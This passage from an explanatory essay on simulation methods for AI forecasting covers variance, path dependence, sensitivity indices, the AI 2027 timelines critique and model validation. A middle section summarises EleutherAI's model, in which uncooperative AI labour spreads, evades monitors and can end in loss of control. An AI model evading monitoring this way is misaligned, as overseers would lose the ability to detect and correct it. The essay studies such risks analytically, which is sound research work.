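A *nested* design separates the two. The modeller draws one set of parameters, runs the model many times with that set and different random numbers, then draws another set and does the same. Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, then splits into two parts by the law of total variance:

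total variance = variance between the averages of the parameter sets + average variance within a set

In the earlier example of a law that follows the first serious incident, the yearly hazard rate of an incident was 0.2 times the gap between capability and governance. About 17% of runs lost control because no incident came in time to bring the law. Suppose the modeller isn't sure about the 0.2 and considers three values equally likely:

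| Hazard rate per unit of gap | Runs that lose control |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 41% |
| 0.2 | 17% |
| 0.4 | 3% |

Overall, 20% of runs end in a loss of control. If that ending counts as 1 and any other as 0, the total variance is 0.160, of which 0.025 comes from the parameter and 0.135 from luck. Luck therefore accounts for about 85% of the variance, even though the parameter changes the probability of losing control about fifteenfold. This is common when the outcome is a yes or a no, because we can know that a run has a 17% chance of going wrong without knowing whether it will.

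*A Nonparametric Bayesian Framework for Uncertainty Quantification in Stochastic Simulation* (2019) derives the split between parameter uncertainty and luck for the average of several runs. The luck term is divided by the number of runs per set, so extra runs reduce it but do not change the parameter uncertainty. With ten runs per set in the example, the averages have a variance of about 0.038. A modeller who attributed all of that variance to the parameter would overstate its effect by more than half. *A stochastic dose-response framework for environmentally persistent pathogens* (2026) corrects for this by estimating the remaining noise and subtracting it.

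Repeats are wasteful if the modeller only wants to estimate the overall 20%. With 10,000 runs, each with its own parameter draw, the estimate is typically off by 0.4 percentage points. With 100 parameter draws and 100 repeats of each, it is typically off by 1.6 points, because the program has sampled the parameter only 100 times. *Analyzing Stochastic Computer Models* (2020), a review, found that the best way to divide a fixed number of runs between new parameter sets and repeats was not well understood. One approach, in *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation* (2026), is to use some of the runs for a pilot stage.

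### How small differences grow

Luck has lasting effects when a model has reinforcing feedback. Suppose that the share of AI work that is misbehaviour grows by a fifth each month, and that developers then remove two percentage points. The two effects cancel at 10%, which is the tipping point. A run that starts at 11% reaches 19% after a year and about 90% after two. A run that starts at 9% has no misbehaviour left after 13 months. The average of the two runs after two years is 45%, which is far from both. Even with a thousand runs on each side, the average would mislead a planner, because a share near 45% almost never lasts.

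The same example shows why timing matters. Removing slightly more than one percentage point at the start is enough to save the run that begins at 11%, but a year later it takes nine percentage points.

*Humans Are More Diverse* defines *path dependence* as an early choice or event changing the later path. This doesn't require a tipping point. For example, suppose two AI companies start with one customer each, and every new customer joins a company with a probability equal to its current market share. After thousands of customers, the shares in any one run barely move. But across runs, the first company's share is as likely to settle near 5% as near 50% or 95%, and the first few customers largely determine where it settles.

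The simulated market in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* produces a similar spread. Its modellers followed one invented company, Orion Labs, through 50 runs in which language models made the decisions. The runs combined five settings for how private the benchmarks were with ten *seeds*, numbers that fix the sequence of random draws. Orion Labs finished with anything from 7% to 81% of the market, and led it in 37 runs. The modellers attribute much of the difference to when the company had its first critical incident:

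| First critical incident | Runs | Highest share reached | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 7 | 5 | below 48% | 7% to 44% |
| Month 20 or later | 8 | 61% to 77% | 32% to 73% |
| Never | 7 | not given | 39% to 74% |

An incident in month 7 hit the company before it had built a large share. But the five runs in the first row all came from one seed, so they are closer to one independent result than to five. Timing also doesn't explain every outcome. The run that ended at 81% is in none of these groups, so it must have had a critical incident before month 20 and recovered.

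### EleutherAI's ensemble

EleutherAI's governability model has no luck of this kind. Once the program has drawn the parameters, the equations for cooperative and uncooperative AI labour determine the rest of the run, and repeating it gives the same trajectory. The variance within a parameter set is zero, so all the differences between runs come from the seven parameters that EleutherAI samples:

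| Parameter | Central value | Sampled range |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage from AI labour | 0.062 | 0.006 to 0.22 in 82% of draws, 0.22 to 0.95 in the rest |
| Leakage from human labour | 0.062 | 0.045 to 0.085 |
| Self-propagation | 1 | 0.85 to 1.35 |
| Evasion relative to monitoring | 2 | 0.73 to 5.48 |
| Observed fraction today | 50% | 30% to 90% |
| Observed fraction in the long run, if nearly all AI cooperates | 50% | 5% to 95% |
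| AI's skill at monitoring relative to people's | 1 | one-third to 3 |

The values are drawn independently, so some combinations are implausible. For example, a draw might have monitors observing 90% of misbehaviour today but only 10% eventually. EleutherAI discards any draw in which the observed fraction would currently be changing by more than 10 percentage points a year. Raising that limit to 20 points makes little difference.

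The program then follows each trajectory until AI labour has grown about 10⁹⁵-fold. No real economy could grow that much, but running the simulation this long ensures that the shares have settled. In 35% of runs, the uncooperative share ends below the 10% threshold.

The 35% figure depends on the ranges in the table. Self-propagation, for instance, has a central value of 1, but 70% of its range lies above that. The program never draws a value below 0.7, though such a value would keep the central path under the line. A modeller who sampled self-propagation from 0.65 to 1.35 would probably find more good runs.

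The run with central parameters passes 20% uncooperative labour more than five years after AI labour overtakes human labour. Most of the sampled runs that end above 20% pass that level much sooner. If AI labour keeps doubling every five months, their median time is 1.4 years, with a quarter taking less than about five months and another quarter more than three years.

### Can anyone tell which path they are on?

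EleutherAI tested whether the rate of misbehaviour that developers observe predicts the ending. It sorted 900 runs by whether the observed rate was at or below today's central estimate of 2.5% when AI labour equalled human labour, and again when AI labour was five times as large. The percentages it reports imply roughly these numbers for every 1,000 runs:

| AI labour relative to human labour | Observed misbehaviour | Runs | Runs that end well | Share that end well |
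|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | At or below 2.5% | 194 | 116 | 60% |
| Equal | Above 2.5% | 806 | 234 | 29% |
| Five times | At or below 2.5% | 228 | 180 | 79% |
| Five times | Above 2.5% | 772 | 170 | 22% |

A low reading suggests that a run will end well, but few runs have one. Two-thirds of the runs that end well have a high reading when AI labour equals human labour, and about half still have one when AI labour is five times human labour. A government that treated every high reading as a sign of failure would raise many false alarms. The later reading is clearer, but AI labour takes about a year to grow fivefold, and by then more than a quarter of the runs that will pass 20% have already done so.

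The way the runs start probably weakens the test's signal. EleutherAI starts every run with a true share of 5% but varies how much of it monitors observe, so the observed rate on the first day ranges from 1.5% to 4.5%. Before the filter, two-thirds of the draws start above 2.5%. Some high readings therefore come from good monitors, which make a good ending more likely. Comparing each run with its own starting level, or choosing the true share so that every observed rate starts at 2.5%, might separate good and bad runs better.

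An observed rate that stays low doesn't guarantee safety. For every good path in the sample, EleutherAI found a bad one whose observed rate stays within two percentage points of the good path's indefinitely. Two points is large relative to today's rate of 2.5%, so a very precise monitor might still distinguish some of these pairs. But the rates OpenAI measured in production already differ by more than two points between systems.

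Bad news is easier to confirm than good news. If developers observe misbehaviour in 20% of AI labour, the true share is at least 20%. By the time AI labour equals human labour, the observed rate in a third of the sampled runs differs by more than one percentage point from the observed rate on every good path.

Sudden failures are also easier to see than gradual ones. EleutherAI compared two paths that start with an observed rate of uncooperative AI of about 2.5% and end with almost all AI uncooperative. In the first, leakage jumps to 0.9 after AI is already doing ten times as much work as people, and the observed rate rises sharply because the new uncooperative systems need time to develop ways of evading monitors. In the second, leakage is high throughout, the true rate is already near 40%, and monitors detect only about 7% of it. This path has no obvious warning sign. EleutherAI uses it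 only as an illustration because such poor monitoring seems implausible to them today.

### When the parameters fluctuate

In one exploratory test, EleutherAI let leakage and self-propagation vary during a run, as they might if uncooperative AI found a new way to spread and developers later blocked it. Runs with the same starting parameters can then end differently. The share that end below 10% falls:

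| Size of the fluctuations | Extreme swings are rare | Extreme swings are more common |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 35% |
| 20% | 29% | 25% |
| 40% | 27% | 20% |

Bad luck affects the outcome more than good luck does. If uncooperative AI spreads well for a period, its share can pass the point of recovery, but a period in which it spreads poorly makes the future only slightly safer. A model that replaces a fluctuating quantity with its average can therefore make the future look too safe, even if the average is right. The equations are less reliable above 10%, so the test is better evidence for the direction of this effect than for its size.

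### Summarising many trajectories

A chart with hundreds of overlapping lines is hard to read, so modellers usually draw bands instead. If they pool good and bad runs, the median may fall between the two groups, like the 45% in the tipping-point example. EleutherAI avoids this by drawing one band for each outcome. But that sorts the runs by how they ended, which an observer couldn't know during a run. The bands can therefore be clearly separate even if the early data barely distinguish the good runs from the bad ones. To find out what an observer could have predicted, the modeller has to group the runs by something visible at the time, as in the tests of observed misbehaviour, and count how many in each group ended well or badly.

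Bands can also hide the extremes of individual runs, because modellers usually calculate them separately for each date. Juul, Græsbøll and colleagues (2020), in *Fixed-time descriptive statistics underestimate extremes of epidemic curve ensembles*, illustrate this with an imaginary island whose epidemiologists know everything about a virus except when it will arrive. Each simulated outbreak peaks at more than 4,000 cases, but on different days. On any one day, most of the outbreaks are not at their peak, so the bands suggest a maximum of 2,000 to 3,000 cases, and the islanders prepare for too small an outbreak.

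The same thing happened in a real Danish ensemble forecast of COVID-19 hospital admissions, where 67% of the runs peaked above the 75th percentile for the day of their peak. An AI risk index that spikes for six months in every run, but in a different year each time, would look similarly mild when summarized by percentiles for each date.

Juul and colleagues recommend ranking whole curves instead. In one method, a program repeatedly picks a random handful of curves, marks the area they span, and gives a point to every curve that stays inside it from start to finish. The curves with the most points form the central band. Another option is to count how often a particular situation occurs, such as at least 300 new patients a day for 20 days in a row. A modeller of AI could count the runs in which uncooperative labour stays above 10% for at least a year, which a chart that summarises each date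 separately can't show.

### Giving two policies the same luck

Chance variation is a particular nuisance when a modeller compares policies, because a small benefit can disappear in the noise. The usual remedy is to give both policies the same random numbers. The variance of the difference between two results A and B is

variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

and shared luck raises the covariance, which measures how far the two results move together.

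In the example of the law, suppose a policy slows the widening of the gap from 0.5 to 0.45 units a year. The share of runs that lose control then falls from 16.5% to 13.5%. With 1,000 runs of each version and separate random numbers, the estimated benefit of 3 points has a standard error, or typical error, of 1.6 points. If each run with the policy is paired with one without it, and both use the same random number to set the date of the incident, the standard error is 0.5 points. Getting the same precision with separate numbers would take almost nine times as many runs. Pairing also identifies the runs in which the policy prevents loss of control, which are those with a random number between 0.135 and 0.165. Runs with lower numbers lose control with or without the policy, and runs with higher numbers keep it either way.

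Starting both versions of a simulation from the same seed doesn't ensure that the same event gets the same random number in each. A program normally takes random numbers in order from one long list. If a policy adds an audit with a random result, the audit uses up a number and every later event gets a different one. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) gives the example of a placebo vaccine. It protects nobody, but checking whether it worked uses extra random numbers, so the simulated epidemic changes anyway. The paper's solution is to calculate each random number from the seed and the identity of the event, such as "company 3, accident, month 14". The event then gets the same number in both versions, whatever happened before it.

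In *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024) matched the random draws in three disease simulations and needed less than a tenth as many runs in some applications. They warn that without matching, a purely beneficial policy can appear harmful more often than it should. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, runs with the same seed share their early incidents but not necessarily the later ones, so pairing runs by seed only partly controls for when incidents occur.

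### Language models need repeated runs

A seed doesn't control what a language model writes. Setting the model's *temperature*, which governs how randomly it picks words, to zero reduces the variation but doesn't remove it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that runs of AI agents on the same task usually diverge within the first few words. In one example, a slight difference in reasoning at the 94th token, or word fragment, led to different strategies and opposite results. Runs of a simulated company that makes dozens of decisions have many more opportunities to diverge.

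*Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) measured how much repeated runs of the same model differ, using a small nested design. Each language model analysed the same artificial data sets three times and gave a yes-or-no conclusion each time. Two runs on identical data disagreed 12% of the time for Opus, 15% for Sol and 20% for Terra. Differences between repeated runs accounted for 26%, 41% and 46% of the variance in a single decision, respectively, so running each model only once per data set would have mixed up its inconsistency with real differences in the data.

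Societies of agents can vary even more. *Emergence World* (2026) placed ten agents in each of five simulated towns for 15 days. Four towns each used a different language model, and the fifth used a mixture. One town had a stable government, while in another all the agents died within four days. Each town ran only once, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from the models.

Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, built their own version of the town and repeated their runs. With identical rules and the same language model, three runs had 33, 4 and 0 crimes. The two towns with fewer crimes were also the ones where most agents had died. In a later study, they compared towns where a reported crime was proven only some of the time with towns where a signed record always proved it. One pair of runs had 65 crimes with uncertain proof and 2 with certain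 proof, while another had 21 and 123. Someone who ran only one of these pairs could have concluded that certain proof nearly eliminates crime or that it multiplies crime by about six. Over all five pairs, the two kinds of town had nearly the same number of crimes, with totals of 260 and 267.

### What more runs buy

When each run has its own independent draws, the standard error of the share that end a certain way is

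√(share × (1 − share) ÷ number of runs)

For a true share of 17%, this gives:

| Number of runs | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.8 percentage points |
| 10,000 | 0.38 |
| 1 million | 0.04 |
| 1 billion | 0.001 |

Halving the sampling error takes four times as many runs. For most purposes, 10,000 runs are plenty, and EleutherAI's 900 already put its 35% within about 1.6 points of the result from an unlimited number. But the "true share" is only the share implied by the model's own assumptions. In the example of the law, if the law only halves the rate at which the gap widens, a billion runs of a model in which the law stops the widening would have almost no sampling error but would still be off by 65 points.

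*AI Futures* (2024), an online book unrelated to the AI Futures Model, advertises "1.3 billion simulated futures". It has placeholders where the names of its authors and their institution should be. It poses six yes-or-no questions, such as whether AGI will arrive and whether democracy will survive, and assigns probabilities to all 64 combinations of answers for each year from 2025 to 2050. It then groups the combinations into three futures with probabilities of 42%, 31% and 27%.

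The book's headline number of 1.3 billion doesn't match its own description. According to its chapter *Research Design*, the total is 64 scenarios × 26 years × 5,000 draws × 4 versions of the model, or about 33 million. The program took 21 seconds to do the whole calculation. Its code, printed in *Monte Carlo Results*, draws new values for every year instead of following one history from 2025 to 2050, so each result describes a single year rather than a possible future.

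The reported precision is also doubtful. The book gives a 44.3% probability of AGI with an uncertainty of 16.9 percentage points, but the printed code draws that probability from a distribution with a standard deviation of only about 5 points. The uncertainty about the most likely of the three futures shrinks from 12 points in 2025 to 1 point in 2050, which the book attributes to paths locking in. But locking in should increase the differences between runs, because each run can settle on a different outcome, as in the example of the two companies.

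More runs can't fix any of these problems, and the inputs are weaker still. *Evidence Assessment*, the chapter on sources, explains that each question starts at a probability of 50%. Each of 120 sources then shifts that probability by an amount that depends on the quality and relevance scores the unnamed authors gave it. The shifts add up on a logarithmic scale, as if every source were independent. The book's 91% probability that AI progress will keep accelerating comes from this method. Twice as many sources of the same kind would have raised it to 99%, even if the new ones only repeated the old ones.

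The answers also influence one another through 22 links, each with a strength, such as 0.25 for the effect of centralised AI development on authoritarian rule. The book gives a one-line reason for each link but no calculation for its strength. As a check, all 22 strengths are multiplied by the same factor (0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2), up to a cap. This tests whether the links are too weak or too strong overall, but not whether one of them is wrong relative to the others or points in the wrong direction.

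## Which assumptions change the answer most?

To find out which assumption matters most, modellers usually change one input at a time and leave the others at their central values.

In the example of the law that follows the first serious incident, two numbers decide how many runs lose control. One, a, is the yearly hazard rate of an incident for each unit of gap between capability and governance. The other, s, is how many units the gap widens each year. The gap reaches 3, which counts as loss of control, after 3 ÷ s years. The hazard up to that point totals 9a ÷ 2s, so

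share of runs that lose control = e^(−9a/2s)

Suppose the modeller considers two values plausible for each number:

| | s = 0.4 | s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0.1 | 32% | 41% |
| a = 0.2 | 11% | 17% |

With the original values, a = 0.2 and s = 0.5, the share is 17%. Halving a raises it to 41%, because only an incident can trigger the law. Lowering s to 0.4 instead reduces it to 11%.

This method needs few model runs. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and trying a low and a high value for each takes 67 runs, including the central one. But the method misses interactions, where the effect of one input depends on the value of another. In the table the interaction is small. Adding the two separate effects to the original 17% gives 35% for the top left cell, while the correct figure is 32%.

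Some assumptions can also affect the result only when they are changed together. Suppose the law works only if parliament passes it and the regulator has enough staff to enforce it, and neither condition holds in the central case. If the modeller changes one condition at a time, every run still ends in loss of control, so the modeller would conclude that neither matters. Changing both reduces the share of runs that end in loss of control to 17%.

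### Dividing up the variance

Variance-based methods avoid this problem by varying all the inputs together. The standard measure is the *Sobol index*, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. For an input X and a result Y, it is

S = Var(E[Y|X]) ÷ Var(Y)

E[Y|X] is the average result when X has a particular value and everything else varies. In the table, the average is 37% when a is 0.1 and 14% when a is 0.2. The variance of those two averages is 133, in squared percentage points, and the variance of all four results is 145, so a has an index of 91%. The averages for s are closer together, at 22% and 29%, so its index is 9%. The remaining 0.2% is the interaction. Luck doesn't appear in this calculation because Y is the share of runs that end in loss of control, not the outcome of a single run.

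The index also means that if researchers found the true value of a, the variance would fall by 91% on average. A modeller with time to investigate only one number should therefore choose a.

In the example with parliament and the regulator, suppose each condition has a 50% chance of holding. Each then has an index of 33%, and the remaining third of the variance comes from their interaction. Modellers often also report a *total-effect index*, which adds every interaction that involves the input. It is 67% for each condition, so neither looks unimportant any more. This requires more computing. A common method for estimating both indices takes N × (k + 2) runs for k inputs, where N is often 1,000 or more. For 33 parameters, that means at least 35,000 runs.

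### One rule against two numbers

If no law follows the incident, a and s don't change the outcome. The gap keeps widening, and every run ends in loss of control within seven and a half years.

A modeller can include this possibility by treating the rule as a third input and drawing at random whether the law follows. If there is a 50% chance that it does, the rule accounts for 95% of the variance and the share due to *a* drops from 91% to 2%. Even if the modeller is 90% sure that the law will follow, the rule accounts for 79% and *a* for 17%.

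Published analyses usually vary the numbers and keep the rules fixed. Anything kept fixed, whether a rule or a number, has a sensitivity index of zero, however much varying it would change the result. For example, the steepness k in Gomez's risk model affected the result far more than everything the simulation sampled, but its index would be zero because Gomez never varied it.

The indices also depend on how widely the modeller lets each input vary. In the formula above, only the ratio of a to s matters, so doubling a has the same effect as halving s. The two inputs get such different indices because the modeller allowed a to double but s to rise by only a quarter. If s could be either 0.25 or 0.5, both would have an index of 48%. A modeller who is overconfident about an input and gives it too narrow a range will therefore find that it hardly matters.

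### Sensitivity in the takeoff models

Epoch AI published several analyses of the Full Takeoff Model on its interactive website. One summarises 10,000 draws of the parameters. A second repeats the exercise with a more aggressive distribution for the computing needed to automate all tasks with 2022 algorithms. Comparing the two tests the modeller's choice of range, which a single set of draws can't do. A third ranks the parameters by importance, but Epoch AI calls that analysis superficial.

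According to the AI Futures Project, computing and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson had assumed. Using the newer figures without changing the equations moves the model's date for human-level AI from about 2040 to about 2030.

For its simpler model, METR fixed one parameter at a time but drew the other seven at random, then recorded the median date at which AI automates 99% of AI research. This is close to calculating E[Y|X], with a median in place of the average. Two parameters delayed the date most:

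- How quickly improvements get harder to find (b). Raising it to 0.9, near the top of its range, gives a median of 2034.
- How much effective compute has to grow to take automation from 50% to 73%. The median reaches 2036 only if the required growth is more than about 37-fold.

The relative importance of labour and computing had surprisingly little effect on the results, because both grow quickly in the model.

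The AI Futures Model's website has sliders for the five parameters that most affect its results, both for when the Automated Coder arrives and for what follows. The most contentious parameter is how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon gets. METR found that changing it could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049, and left time horizons out of its own model partly for this reason. When Daniel Kokotajlo tried a plain exponential trend with the rest of his settings unchanged, the Automated Coder arrived five years later, in 2034. But when he also assumed that the horizon doubles every four months, as it seemed to have done recently, the exponential trend gave 2030. The effect of the curve's shape therefore depends on the doubling time.

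### titotal's critique of the *AI 2027* dates

In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the timelines model behind *AI 2027*. Much of it concerns the simpler of the model's two methods, which is based on time horizons.

The forecasters gave 45% weight to a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, n doublings take

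10 × T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

However large n is, this never exceeds 10 × T. The forecasters' central value for T was 4.5 months, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months wherever it starts. The following table shows how long AI would take to reach a horizon of ten working years (20,000 hours), ignoring any help that AI gives to research. In the first row the horizon starts at 15 minutes and initially doubles in 4.5 months, and each later row changes one of these assumptions:

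| | Exponential curve | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 73 months | 37 months |
| Start at 1 minute | 91 months | 40 months |
| Start at 15 nanoseconds | 234 months | 45 months |
| Require 100 working years | 88 months | 39 months |
| First doubling takes 9 months | 147 months | 74 months |

On the accelerating curve, the date depends almost entirely on the first doubling time and the 10% by which each later doubling time shrinks. It barely depends on the measured horizon, which is the most solid data in the method, or on the required horizon, which people dispute by a factor of a thousand or more. An AI that could manage only 15 nanoseconds of work today would reach the target eight months later than one that could manage 15 minutes.

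The original simulation drew the doubling time at random but always made each doubling 10% shorter than the last. Changing that 10% to 5% would lengthen the 37 months to 51, and changing it to 15% would shorten them to 28. The published spread of dates allowed for a different type of curve, but not for uncertainty about this percentage in the accelerating one.

METR's data can't determine which curve is right. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to it, each with three adjustable numbers, and both matched the 11 data points about equally well. One reaches an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other gives a horizon of a few months then. titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible story about which data points to trust, and their forecasts for the superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never.

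The critique also found problems in the other method, "benchmarks and gaps". In the write-up, the forecasters fitted a curve to AI systems' scores on RE-Bench, the collection of research-engineering tasks, but the simulation used dates they had entered by judgement. A widely shared graph of time horizons didn't come from the timelines model either. It showed a simplified curve that the forecasters had drawn, on which each doubling was supposed to be 15% easier.

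### The forecasters' reply

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* rejects most of the criticism but acknowledges several errors. The project paid titotal $500 for finding them.

The most consequential assumption was a bug in how AI's contribution to research grew. The model began with AI making research 1.1 times as fast as it would be without AI, and ended with a superhuman coder making it 8.5 times as fast. At the halfway point, the program used the geometric mean of the two, 3.06. Lifland had meant it to interpolate only the extra speed above 1, which gives 1.87. titotal had noticed the problem by running the model backwards, which implied that in earlier years AI had made research slower than it would have been without AI. Fixing the bug moved the median date nine months later. Varying the model's parameters wouldn't have revealed the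 bug, because the interpolation formula wasn't a parameter.

After the project also corrected other problems, including some found by another critic, Peter Johnson, this method's median date moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

The project still defends the accelerating curve and now thinks it should have given it more than 45% weight. It argues that AI will eventually beat people at tasks of any length, and that long tasks mostly require general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, which carry over from one long task to another. Doubling the horizon from 1,000 years to 2,000 should therefore take less progress than doubling it from one minute to two, which depends more on separate pieces of specialised knowledge.

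This is a reasonable argument that growth will accelerate at some point, but the forecast depends on when and by how much. Lifland tried to estimate this from his experience of coding, without first checking what his answers implied for the model. When he compared the step from one hour to four hours with the step from one week to four weeks, his answer implied that each doubling is about 7% easier than the last. Comparing the step from one to four weeks with the step from one to four years implied about 30%. By his estimate, the curve accelerates too much at short horizons relative to long ones. The project kept the curve because it found no better one that was as simple, and lowered the central value from 10% to 8%.

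The AI Futures Project agrees with titotal that many curves fit the data and that the recent speed-up is weak evidence for acceleration. They disagree mainly about whether a model with such weak support should influence decisions. titotal thinks it shouldn't, and recommends plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. Lifland replies that some decisions can't avoid assumptions about when AI will arrive. Law school, for example, is expensive and its value depends on the next few decades, so a student who ignores AI when deciding whether to go is in effect assuming that it will arrive late. This is a good reason to estimate dates, but it doesn't show that a detailed model estimates them better than a few simple extrapolations.

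### What the rebuilt model changed

The new AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, dropped the RE-Bench step and started its simulations in 2012, so that anyone could compare them with the past. With the accelerating curve and median parameters, the old model had predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027. The new one predicted December 2031. The AI Futures Project divided the five-year difference roughly as follows:

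| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| New estimates for various parameters | 1 year |
| Slower growth in computing and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing as well as labour | 1 year |

Revising the model's structure changed the modellers' forecast much more than new data did. The first and last rows, which are mainly changes to the equations, account for about three of the five years. New measurements of the time horizon, which had grown more slowly than in the old model's central path, account for only about 0.6 years.

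A breakdown like this can depend on the order in which the modeller changes the inputs. In the earlier table, going from an exponential curve with nine-month doublings to an accelerating one that starts at 4.5 months cuts the wait from 147 months to 37. The change in shape accounts for 73 months of that 110-month reduction if it is made first, but only 36 if the doubling time is changed first. Total-effect indices would at least show how much of the difference the two inputs share.

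The new model's dates soon moved again. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Based on measurements, he had shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, which on an exponential curve reduces the time to reach a given horizon by 27%. He had also lowered the required horizon from three years to one, a judgement he made because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new pace.

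By August, Lifland and colleagues had acknowledged that disagreement about the curve's shape could lead to vastly different predictions, which was another reason for adding coding uplift and revenue. In November, they calculated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by as much as *AI 2027* had predicted for five months later. If that is right, the story's early dates look better than they did when titotal criticised them. But the new estimate is weak evidence about the 10%, because it doesn't use time horizons.

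### Inputs that move together

The forecasters replied that the 15-nanosecond example is misleading because it lowers the starting horizon without changing the doubling time. In their view, doublings get easier because AI becomes more capable, so a less capable AI should also start with slower doublings.

Even for a modest change in the starting horizon, the delay depends heavily on whether the first doubling time changes too. Suppose AI's horizon today were one minute instead of 15. If the first doubling still took 4.5 months, the superhuman coder would arrive about three months later. If the doubling time instead followed the same curve back to one minute, the first doubling would take 6.8 months and the delay would be about 23 months, so the starting horizon would matter a great deal. But this defence works only if one already accepts the curve, because the 6.8 months comes from it.

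Links between inputs also change the spread of an ensemble. In the law example, fast progress in AI might both widen the gap faster and cause more incidents, so high values of a would come with high values of s. The only possible results would then be 32% and 17%. Alternatively, countries that neglect governance might also have companies that conceal their accidents, so fewer incidents would come to light. Low values of a would then come with high values of s, and the results would be 41% and 11%. This spread is almost twice as wide, although a and s have the same ranges in both cases.

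Sobol indices are hard to interpret when inputs are correlated. If a and s always move together, knowing either one is enough to know the result, so both have an index of 100%. The analysis can't show which of them a policy should try to change.

METR drew its assumptions independently, except for some that became linked when they were converted into the model's parameters. The AI Futures Project deliberately linked the parameters for how quickly AI improves at coding and at research taste. Partly as a result, early dates and fast takeoffs tend to occur in the same simulations. In 17% of all the project's simulations, each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes less than about 70% as long as the one before, counting only improvements in taste. The share is 35% among simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027.

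Even the direction of this link is uncertain. Kokotajlo has suggested that takeoff might be extremely fast if AI arrives late, because companies would have accumulated far more computing power by then. Reversing the link would make an early superhuman coder less alarming and a late one more alarming, even if the model's median date stayed the same. Modellers can check how much this matters by running the ensemble with the link, without it, and with it reversed.

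### Comparing models with different structures

*AI 2027* left out diminishing returns, and no amount of resampling would have revealed the omission. Comparing its results with those of a model that used different equations might have, because someone would have had to explain why the answers differed.

Several models and extrapolations now predict roughly comparable milestones:

| Method | Milestone | Median or central date |
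|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model, original inputs | Human-level AI | about 2040 |
| Full Takeoff Model, updated inputs | Human-level AI | about 2030 |
| GATE, median parameters | Human-level AI | 2034 |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025, Lifland's inputs | Automated Coder | late 2030 |
| METR's simpler model | 99% of AI research automated | 2032 |
| Extending AI companies' revenue growth | $100 trillion a year | end of 2031 |

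Outside the first row, the dates fall within about four years of one another. Updating the inputs of the Full Takeoff Model moved its date by ten years. This suggests that using up-to-date inputs matters more than choosing among these particular sets of equations.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the later models descend from the Full Takeoff Model and would all be wrong if effective compute turned out to be a poor guide to what AI can do. The revenue forecast doesn't depend on effective compute, but it makes the bold assumption that revenue will multiply by 4.1 every year, starting from about $20 billion in late 2025. If revenue only doubled each year, it would reach $100 trillion in about 2038.

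Two models can also agree because their differences cancel. METR made several assumptions that delay automation, such as that AI can never do the last fraction of the work and that plentiful labour on one task can never make up for a shortage on another. But it also assumed that enough extra computing can produce any amount of progress even if labour stays constant. That assumption brings the date forward, and the AI Futures Model doesn't allow it. To find out whether the agreement is a coincidence, a modeller would have to switch these assumptions within a single program, first one at a time and then in combination.

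METR concludes that any reasonable model of this kind will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down. Like the law in the invented example, each exception is a rule that could affect the result more than all the numbers. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's reply raised the first exception, estimating a chance above 50% that superintelligence needs at least one more technological breakthrough.

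A modeller could add a breakthrough as a random event. If half of the runs needed one, and its hazard rate were 0.1 a year, about a quarter of all runs would still lack it after seven years, whatever their other parameters. The hazard rate would be a guess, and AI that speeds up research might well raise it. But leaving the event out is also a guess, because it assumes that no run needs a breakthrough beyond the steady progress already in the equations.

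## How can such a model be checked against reality?

Comparing models with each other can expose an assumption on which they differ, but finding a mistake they all share requires comparing them with the world. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, the Stanford simulation of the market for AI models, draws on a framework by the simulation researcher Robert Sargent that separates three kinds of check. Verification checks that the code does what the modeller intended. Conceptual validation checks that the mechanisms are plausible for the model's purpose. Operational validation checks the output against the real system's behaviour. A program that correctly solves the wrong equations can pass verification and fail both kinds of validation.

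### Code and mechanisms

The easiest way to verify a program is to run it on a case with a known answer. In the example of the law that follows the first serious incident, exactly 16.5% of runs lose control, so a version that gives 30% has a fault. Extreme inputs are also useful. If there is no leakage and no uncooperative AI at the start, EleutherAI's equations should keep the uncooperative share at zero. Running a model backwards can also reveal faults, and titotal found signs of the bug in the *AI 2027* timelines this way.

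A model's code can also become inaccurate without anyone changing it. The AI Futures Project used to assume that AI progress today is as fast as it would be if people did all the research. This simplification was harmless while AI contributed little. By August 2026, AI was contributing enough that the assumption would have made the forecast dates too early, so the project removed it.

Modellers can check each causal link in a model separately. For example, the growth models assume that faster coding lets researchers run more experiments. METR's interviews at Anthropic support this, according to *前OpenAI研究员改口*, a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). One researcher said that some ideas used to take a day or two just to code and start running, and that AI's help had made it worthwhile to try more of them. Others hand ten ideas to AI agents at once. These interviews are good evidence that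 the link exists, but modellers can't use them to determine whether a hundredfold increase in labour multiplies research output by two or by five.

### Only one history

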